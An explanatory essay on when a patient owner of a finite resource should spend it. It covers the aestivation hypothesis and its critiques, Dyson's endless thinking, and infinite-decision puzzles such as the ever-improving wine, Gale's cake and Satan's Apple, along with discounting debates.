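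Other precautions are less worthwhile. Stars lose so little of their mass as light that the owner could leave them burning. Galaxies fling out gas and stars when they collide, but steering one out of the way would use about 3.5% of its total mass even with perfect engines. Most of a galaxy is dark matter, so engines that could run only on ordinary matter would use up nearly all of the galaxy's supply.

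The owner would also need machines to guard the store, repair it and wake everyone at the right time. The machines would have to stop members of the civilization from waking early and spending the shared energy. Sandberg and colleagues therefore assume that the sleeping civilization is a singleton, or close to one.

### How much of the gain is usable

At the floor temperature, a civilization could erase bits only extremely slowly. Even one spread over a region 160 million light-years in radius would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Some theories predict that protons, and with them all ordinary matter, will eventually decay. If that takes 10³⁴ years, the civilization would have time for roughly 10¹⁷ erasures. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second completes that many operations in under two minutes.

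The civilization could work faster, but its own waste heat would warm it. The table shows how much this would reduce the gain, based on Sandberg and colleagues' temperatures.

| Working temperature | Reason for working at it | Gain over working at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | Nothing colder is available | 10³⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | Further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable | 270 million |
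| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | The owner wants to use up a supercluster's matter within 10³³ years | 360,000 |

A 360,000-fold gain is still a good reason to wait, and the background radiation would be cold enough to allow it in about 220 billion years. But the gain applies only to owners whose goals take less energy to achieve in the cold, so someone who wants rose gardens at room temperature would gain much less.

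### Why there may be no need to sleep yet

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept Landauer's bound but think Sandberg and colleagues misapplied it. Bennett, a physicist, showed that computation can be reversible.

Their argument starts from the fact that erasing a computer's memory moves disorder, which physicists call entropy, out of the memory and into something else. The background radiation is already as disordered as it can be at its temperature, so it can take in more entropy only along with heat. The colder the background is, the less heat this requires. If the background were the only place to put entropy, waiting for it to cool would therefore reduce the energy needed for erasure.

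Today entropy can go to many other places, because the universe is full of hot things near cold things, and any such pair can take in entropy until both reach the same temperature. Suppose an owner has two insulated tanks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and each takes one joule to warm by one degree. An engine running on the temperature difference can erase about 4.7 × 10²² bits before both tanks reach 250 K. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, and the tanks still hold all their original energy afterward.

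Only then does the owner have a reason to wait. To erase more bits, it has to let heat flow from the tanks to the background. The number it can erase is

N = C (R − 1 − ln R) / (k ln 2)

where C is the energy needed to warm both tanks by one degree, k is Boltzmann's constant, and R is the temperature of the tanks divided by that of the background. At today's background temperature, N is about 2 × 10²⁵. At the floor it is about 2 × 10⁵⁵. An owner who ran the tanks down to 2.7 K now would give up about 99% of those later erasures, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating the seed corn.

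The first 4.7 × 10²² erasures are different because the owner gets the same total whether it uses them early or saves them for the end. In his blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson says there is no "penalty for early withdrawal". A computer also wastes less when it runs slowly, which is a reason to start early.

Bennett and colleagues add that an owner could trap some of the background radiation in insulated boxes and use it as another tank. They conclude that an owner has no reason to sleep until it controls all the matter within reach and has brought that matter to one temperature.

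Much of the original idea still holds. In the example, nearly all the erasures still come at the end, so an owner who wants as many as possible should save its energy until the universe is cold. It can stay awake until then with almost no loss, as long as it stores its waste heat instead of releasing it. Bennett and colleagues doubt that even the late gain would occur in a realistic universe, where insulation is imperfect and a tank exchanges heat with the thinning background ever more slowly.

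Sandberg confirmed by email that their summary of the argument was fair, though they don't claim that he endorsed their model of it. More recent papers treat the question as disputed. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, takes no side, but points out that sleepers would still need machines that watch, repair and compute now. Garrett also describes a way to get some of the benefit without waiting. A computer far enough from its star to cool to 10 K can erase 30 times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature.

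Sandberg and colleagues mention that the largest black holes are already far colder than the background radiation. By their formula, a black hole with the mass of a billion Suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. If an owner could dump waste heat into it, each joule could in principle support about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as much computation as at 2.7 K.

### Thinking for ever on a finite store

Much earlier, the physicist Dyson (1979) had studied a more ambitious version of the problem in *Time without end*, asking whether a society could go on thinking forever with a limited amount of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, and that a copy built to run at half the temperature would think the same thoughts at half the speed.

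Such a copy uses a quarter of the power and takes twice as long for each thought, so each thought uses half as much energy. If a society keeps cooling at the right rate, it can keep thinking forever on a finite amount of energy.

The difficulty is getting rid of heat. The heat a society produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate part of the time while its radiators keep working, and to sleep more as it gets colder. In his example, when the universe is 16 times its present age, the society runs at about 106 K instead of 300 K and is awake 35% of the time. By then it has experienced twice as much as it would have by today. A society as complex as humanity could continue like this forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight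 hours.

Dyson's society starts thinking at once and gradually slows down, whereas Sandberg's sleepers do nothing for a trillion years and then start. Both plans rely on the universe getting colder. Dyson's requires the cooling to continue forever, and in 1979 most physicists expected the universe's expansion to slow down, not speed up.

The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating changed this. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) pointed out that the temperature floor sets a minimum energy for each thought. A refrigerator could make a mind colder than its surroundings, but running it would use more energy than it saved. A finite store of energy is therefore enough for only a finite number of thoughts, which makes Dyson's endless life impossible. The same temperature floor determines when Sandberg's sleepers should wake up.

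Krauss and Starkman thought hibernation would fail even if the universe had no minimum temperature. Something has to wake the sleepers, and an alarm clock uses energy. Any clock will also break eventually, and nobody can mend it if everyone is asleep. In any case, a society with limited memory must either erase old thoughts, which takes energy, or repeat them.

According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that the scheme could still work for minds built like analog computers, which work with continuously varying quantities. But he accepted that it fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney (2002) found that the scheme could survive if dark energy weakens over time, as DESI's results hint. The temperature floor would then keep falling, in many cases fast enough for Dyson's plan. Even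 so, anyone with a finite memory would eventually have to forget, so Freese and Kinney concluded that life might be immortal but individuals would not.

Krauss and Starkman's limits apply only after more than 10⁵⁰ years. An owner who wants a very long and full life, rather than an endless one, need not worry about them and faces more urgent threats from rivals and accidents.

### Keeping a store safe for a trillion years

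Owners who sleep while they wait for the universe to cool may tempt others to take their resources. In a forum thread on *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one reader objected that anyone who used matter and energy now would multiply and displace those who saved theirs. Another replied that the paper assumes owners can hold their territory. Sandberg and colleagues, who wrote the paper, call that assumption hard to judge. They think defenders would probably win because moving weapons over long distances takes a lot of resources, but an attacker could gather forces from an ever wider region to strike at one point.

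If defence is as easy as Millidge thinks, guarding the stored energy might use little of it. But some guards would always have to stay awake, and Hanson expects that watching for attacks and being ready to respond would keep owners substantially active. Neighbours might also find it hard to tell whether the energy was meant for happy simulations or for war.

Even good guards can fail, and the risk adds up over a trillion years. Suppose an owner has a single store, faces the same small risk each year of losing all of it, and receives the full gain of 10³⁰ if it survives for 1.4 trillion years. The last column shows the average return compared with spending everything today.

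| Yearly risk of losing the store | Chance that it lasts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 25% | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1.2 million | 8 × 10²³ |
| 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 0.4 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10⁶⁰⁸ | Practically nothing |

A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to growth of only about 5% per billion years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile, on average, only if the risk of losing the store is below about 5% per billion years. If 99% of organisations cease to exist within a century, their risk is about 4.5% a year, roughly 900 million times that threshold.

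Averages also make waiting look better than it is for most owners. At a risk of 1 in 100 billion a year, the average gain is enormous, but the owner almost certainly ends up with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to be sure of a good life for their people would refuse that bet. They might wait only 220 billion years, for a 360,000-fold gain with an 11% chance of success at the same yearly risk, or not wait at all.

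The owner could reduce the risk of losing everything by dividing the store. If it were split among 20 million vaults that each faced the 1-in-100-billion risk independently, about 17 would probably survive, and each would be worth far more at the end than the whole store is today. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg similarly suggests that civilizations seem to collapse through bad luck rather than old age, so the best protection is to have several and let the survivors resettle whatever the others lose. Dividing the store protects against accidents, but it would not protect against a rival who could take one vault after another or a fault that all the guards shared.

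The danger from rivals may also end long before the wait does. Once expansion has separated the clusters of galaxies, only rivals inside an owner's cluster could still threaten it. If the owner were in danger for only the first 120 billion years and perfectly safe afterwards, it would on average get more from its energy by waiting than by using it immediately, provided the yearly risk during the dangerous period was below about 1 in 1.7 billion.

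Shulman, in a comment on the post about Eudaimonians and Locusts, acknowledged that the needs of defence might spoil plans to use energy slowly over trillions of years. The owner could at least use its energy for computation now. It would lose the gain from waiting for the universe to cool but still get something it valued. With enough warning, it could wait until an attack was on its way and then burn the store, leaving the attacker no energy to take. That threat might deter a rival who wanted the energy, but not one who only wanted the territory.

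## Problems in which the best time to spend never comes

If the cooling had no limit, Sandberg's sleepers might never wake. Philosophers and economists have found the same difficulty in much simpler problems with one owner and no rivals.

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage. Suppose the owner lives forever and doesn't mind waiting, and the wine is worth one point on the first day and gains one point each day after that.

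No day is the best one to open the bottle, because the wine will always be a point better the next day. An owner who waits whenever the wine will be better tomorrow therefore never opens it and gets nothing, which is worse than drinking it on the first day. Keynes's tailor follows the same rule when he lets the debt owed to him double every year instead of collecting it.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, point out a mistake in this kind of reasoning. In one example, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The next evening, before the man has enjoyed his two days, God repeats the offer. The man accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Similarly, the owner of the wine compares drinking it today with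 drinking it tomorrow, although he won't drink it tomorrow either.

The owner can notice the mistake and still not know what to do. If he will never drink the wine later, he should drink it now. But tomorrow he could reason the same way and drink it then, so he would do better to wait today.

### A cake for infinitely many people

Economists face this problem when they ask how to share a fixed stock among everyone who will ever live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives an example, which it attributes to David Gale, in which infinitely many generations must share one cake that never goes stale. Each generation gets less pleasure from each extra mouthful than from its previous one, and everyone's pleasure counts equally, no matter when they live.

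If two generations have slices of different sizes, moving some cake from the larger slice to the smaller one raises total pleasure. So the best division would have to be equal. But infinitely many generations can have equal slices of one cake only if each slice has size zero, and that is the worst division.

Suppose a generation's pleasure is the square root of its share of the cake. If 100 generations share the cake equally, each gets a tenth of a point, and the total is 10 points. If 10,000 generations share it, the total is 100 points. The total keeps rising as more generations are included, but if infinitely many share the cake equally, each gets nothing and the total is zero.

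### Ramsey's rule for saving

Ramsey avoided this difficulty in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* with his idea of bliss, a maximum level of enjoyment. His families can also earn interest, which a cake does not pay. He refused to discount later enjoyments, and asked how much people should save to make their total shortfall from bliss, added up over all time, as small as possible. His answer was

saving × marginal utility = bliss − present enjoyment

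where marginal utility is the enjoyment that one more pound of spending would bring.

Keynes gave him a simple way to see why. Suppose a family saves £300 a year. If it spends £1 more this year, it needs an extra 1/300 of a year to save the same amount, so it reaches bliss that much later. The family should save the amount at which the pleasure from spending one more pound equals the loss from this delay.

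In Ramsey's illustration, a family enjoys 3 points a year if it spends £200, and 8 points, which is bliss, if it spends £5,000. With an income of £500, it should spend £200 and save £300. Spending one more pound would add 1/60 of a point to its enjoyment, but saving one pound less would delay bliss by 1/300 of a year. Since the family's present enjoyment is 5 points a year below bliss, that delay would also lose it 1/60 of a point.

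Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving. But the family always spends something, and as it gets closer to bliss it has less reason to save. Each delay also costs the family some time at a higher standard of living. The owner of the wine has no such loss, because a bottle opened a year later gives just as long an evening.

### How much a very patient owner spends

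In later models, where people always want more, an owner with discount rate ρ who earns interest at rate r lets spending grow at (r − ρ)/γ a year, where γ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Wealth has to grow at the same rate to support this, so the fraction of wealth the owner spends each year is

r − (r − ρ)/γ

If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to the owner (logarithmic utility), γ is 1. The interest rate then cancels out, and the owner spends a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount rate. The table shows the results for a fortune of 1,000 that earns 5% a year.

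| Discount rate | Spending in the first year | Share of income saved | Years until it spends as much as an owner with a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 40% | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 80% | 55 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 117 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 99.8% | 191 |
| Zero | 0 | 100% | Never |

Each owner with a positive discount rate eventually spends more than the less patient ones. The owner with a discount rate of zero never spends anything. The values that Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 study of climate change imply a saving rate of 98%, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls outlandish.

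Perfect patience does not always have this effect. If γ is 1.5, a perfectly patient owner saves two thirds of its income and spends the rest. This is because enjoyment has a ceiling when γ is above 1, as in Ramsey's theory, although the owner approaches the ceiling without ever reaching it. When γ is 1 or less, enjoyment can grow without limit. If γ is 0.8, the formula gives a saving rate of 125% of income, which is impossible, so a perfectly patient owner has no best plan.

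The economist Pavel Potužák describes an argument by Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey that, without discounting, interest compounding forever would lead people to postpone all their income. The case in which γ is 1.5 shows that compounding interest does not necessarily have this effect.

### Do later people have to count for less?

Harrod, another English economist, agreed with Ramsey that discounting future people's welfare was wrong. Tjalling Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, thought it was too early to decide because the problem of growth was unfamiliar. He wanted to see what each principle would lead to before choosing one.

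Koopmans found that some principles leave no best plan. Suppose the population keeps growing by 1% a year and everyone's welfare counts equally. Each year's people then matter 1% more in total than the previous year's, which has the same effect as a discount rate of minus 1%. He showed that when larger generations count for more in this way, delaying the reward for an early sacrifice a little longer is always better. His model still had a best plan at a discount rate of zero if he counted only the average person's welfare.

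Koopmans and Peter Diamond also proved a more general result about ranking endless streams of welfare. It seems reasonable to require that a stream rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that a tiny change in a stream not cause a large jump in its value. Any numerical measure that meets both requirements has to give some generations less weight than others.

*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) recounts a simpler argument by Kenneth Arrow. In it, the first generation can make an investment that brings later generations a hundredth of a unit a year, forever, for each unit it gives up. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite, so the first generation should give up almost everything. However much it gives up, short of its whole income, giving up more would be better. With a discount rate of 2%, the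 same benefit is worth only half a unit today for each unit given up, and the investment is no longer obviously worthwhile.

Discounting can produce an answer, but that doesn't show that the answer is fair. If someone thinks a person born in 3000 matters as much as anyone else, easier calculations give them no reason to change their mind.

Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed another solution in 1965, the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals instead of infinite sums. One plan is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its total so far is never smaller. Suppose one plan gives people 10 units of welfare every year, and another gives 9 in the first year and 10.1 in every later year. Both add up to infinity, but the second plan draws level in the eleventh year and then stays ahead, so it is better by this criterion.

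Some plans keep overtaking each other in total yield. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* compares a plan that yields 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ... in successive years with one that yields 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, .... The first has the higher total after every odd year and the second after every even year, so the overtaking criterion cannot rank them.

This criterion doesn't help with the wine either. Opening the bottle on day 1,001 overtakes opening it on day 1,000, and opening it on any day overtakes never opening it. The owner can now rank all the days, but none is best. The cake also has no best division under this criterion.

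### Satan's Apple

The man who went to Hell made a mistake by ignoring his later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case in which someone considers her later choices and still ends up with a disastrous outcome. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. Eve's first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much of the apple as possible.

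Satan asks her to think only about piece 1. If she takes finitely many other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple at no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have piece 1 too. Either way, she does better by taking it. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she can reject Satan's argument. In a finite problem, a choice that is better whatever else one does belongs in the best overall plan. Eve has no best plan, because she could always take one more piece, but she can still take a million pieces and stay in the Garden.

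The problem is harder if Eve decides about one piece at a time, ever faster, so that she finishes within an hour. She might resolve to stop after a million pieces, but she would then have as good a reason to take the next one as she had for the others. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve cannot bind herself, and is sure that each choice has no effect on later ones, it is rational for her to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cannot keep her in the Garden by refusing it.

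On their view, Eve loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself, not because she reasons badly. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* and argues that such a disaster can count against a theory of rational choice. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that people like Eve can be exploited through a series of trades, even though nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. This dispute hardly matters to an owner who wants to spend a fortune, because an owner who never spends it is no better off for being rational.

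Some decision theorists would let Eve treat her choice as evidence of what she will do later. If she expected all her choices to be alike, she would refuse the first piece and every later one, and so stay in the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because refusing one piece does not cause her to refuse the rest.

### Committing to a date, or accepting less than the best

An owner who could commit in advance to a date would be certain to drink the wine. For example, he could order a servant to pour it on day 1,000,000, even if he objects when the day comes. Any date he picks is better than never drinking it, but that doesn't tell him which to choose, since the wine would be twice as good on day 2,000,000.

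Eve's commitment would have to be almost perfect. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she had a one-in-ten-million chance of accidentally taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

Accidents would help the owner of the wine. If he had a one-in-ten-million chance each day of opening the bottle by mistake, he would be certain to drink it eventually, after about 27,000 years on average, when it would be worth about ten million points. But if he could choose the chance, a smaller one would always give a better average, so he would again have no best choice.

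A limit on how good the wine can get makes choosing a date easier. Suppose that after *t* years its quality, as a share of the highest possible, is

1 − e^(−gt)

with g at 2% a year. It reaches 95% after 150 years and 99% after 230. There is still no best day, because it goes on improving very slightly. But an owner who drinks it after 230 years gives up at most 1% of what he could ever have had. By then, waiting another year would improve the wine by only a fiftieth of a percentage point. If he doesn't care about differences that small, he can stop without having to bind himself.

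Without a limit, "good enough" has no such natural meaning. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine God letting someone choose any finite lifespan. If the benefit of extra years levels off, they suggest picking a large number. If each year is worth as much as the last, a longer life is always better, so no number is large enough. Someone who still wanted to choose would have to set an arbitrary target, which might be perfectly sensible.

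### When the owner might lose the wine

So far the owner has been certain that the wine would still be there. Ramsey called wars and earthquakes the most serious thing his theory left out, because they destroy savings as well as the interest on them. Suppose the owner has the same small risk *h* each year of losing the bottle. The chance that it survives for *t* years is e^(−ht), so the average value of waiting that long is

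e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−gt))

At first the wine improves quickly and waiting is worth the risk. Later it hardly improves, but the owner still risks losing an excellent bottle. He should drink it when one more moment of waiting would lose as much on average as it gains:

g e^(−gt) = h (1 − e^(−gt))

Solving this for *t* gives the best time to drink:

t = ln((g + h)/h) / g

With g at 2% and h at 0.1%, that is about 152 years. The table shows other levels of risk.

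| Yearly risk of loss | Best time to drink | Quality by then | Chance that the bottle survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 years | 67% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 152 years | 95% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 265 years | 99.5% | 97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1,186 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| None | Never | | |

Even a tiny risk of losing the wine gives the owner a best date to drink it, and that date isn't very far off. If the risk comes from thieves, having rivals leads the owner to drink the wine sooner.

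Risk does not always solve the problem. If the wine's value grew by 2% a year without limit, the average value of waiting would keep rising by 1.9% a year despite a 0.1% annual risk of losing the bottle. After 10,000 years the average would be enormous, but the owner would have only about one chance in 22,000 of still having the bottle. An owner who cared only about the average would keep waiting until he lost it. If the value rose by a fixed amount each year instead, the best time to drink would be after 1,000 years. But he would again have no reason to stop waiting if he made the cellar safer so quickly that the risk always stayed below the percentage gain from waiting.

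The risk of extinction works similarly when generations share a stock. Someone who cares equally about all future people must still allow for the chance that they will never exist, so a constant yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as a discount rate. If the generations sharing Gale's cake had logarithmic utility and a 0.1% risk of dying out each year, the best plan would be to eat 0.1% of the remaining cake every year. On average, half the cake would be left when they died out.

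Chichilnisky and colleagues use this to answer Koopmans and Arrow. They show that we can coherently add up everyone's welfare, with equal weight for each person who lives, if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's welfare has an upper and a lower limit. The expected number is finite if population eventually stops growing and some yearly risk of extinction remains, however small. It would be infinite if population grew by 1% a year forever and the yearly risk of extinction were only 0.1%.

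### What a finite universe supplies

In a universe with limited resources, growth has a limit, and that can be enough to make patient owners spend. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) models an economy in which returns to capital do not diminish but resources are limited. Very patient people in this model invest first and reach the largest possible stock of capital after a finite time. Because they cannot add to it, they then stop saving and consume at a steady rate indefinitely.

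The cake is also easier to divide if slices have a minimum size, because its owner can't keep cutting them thinner forever. If Krauss and Starkman are right that a store of energy can support only a finite number of thoughts, an owner who wants as many as possible can have all of them.

The same reasoning gives the cautious singleton a time to start spending. It loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe for each year it spends making sure of its values. Suppose that thinking for a million years halves whatever it would still lose through bad choices (an invented figure). The formula for the wine then gives a best thinking time of about 12 million years. The singleton would lose about a quarter of a percent of the galaxies by waiting that long, and bad choices would then lose it only 0.03% of the remaining galaxies' value.

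None of this applies if the limits don't exist. If fading dark energy let the universe keep cooling forever, the sleepers would spend their resources only if they faced a lasting risk of loss, had a limit to how much they wanted, or could commit themselves to a date.
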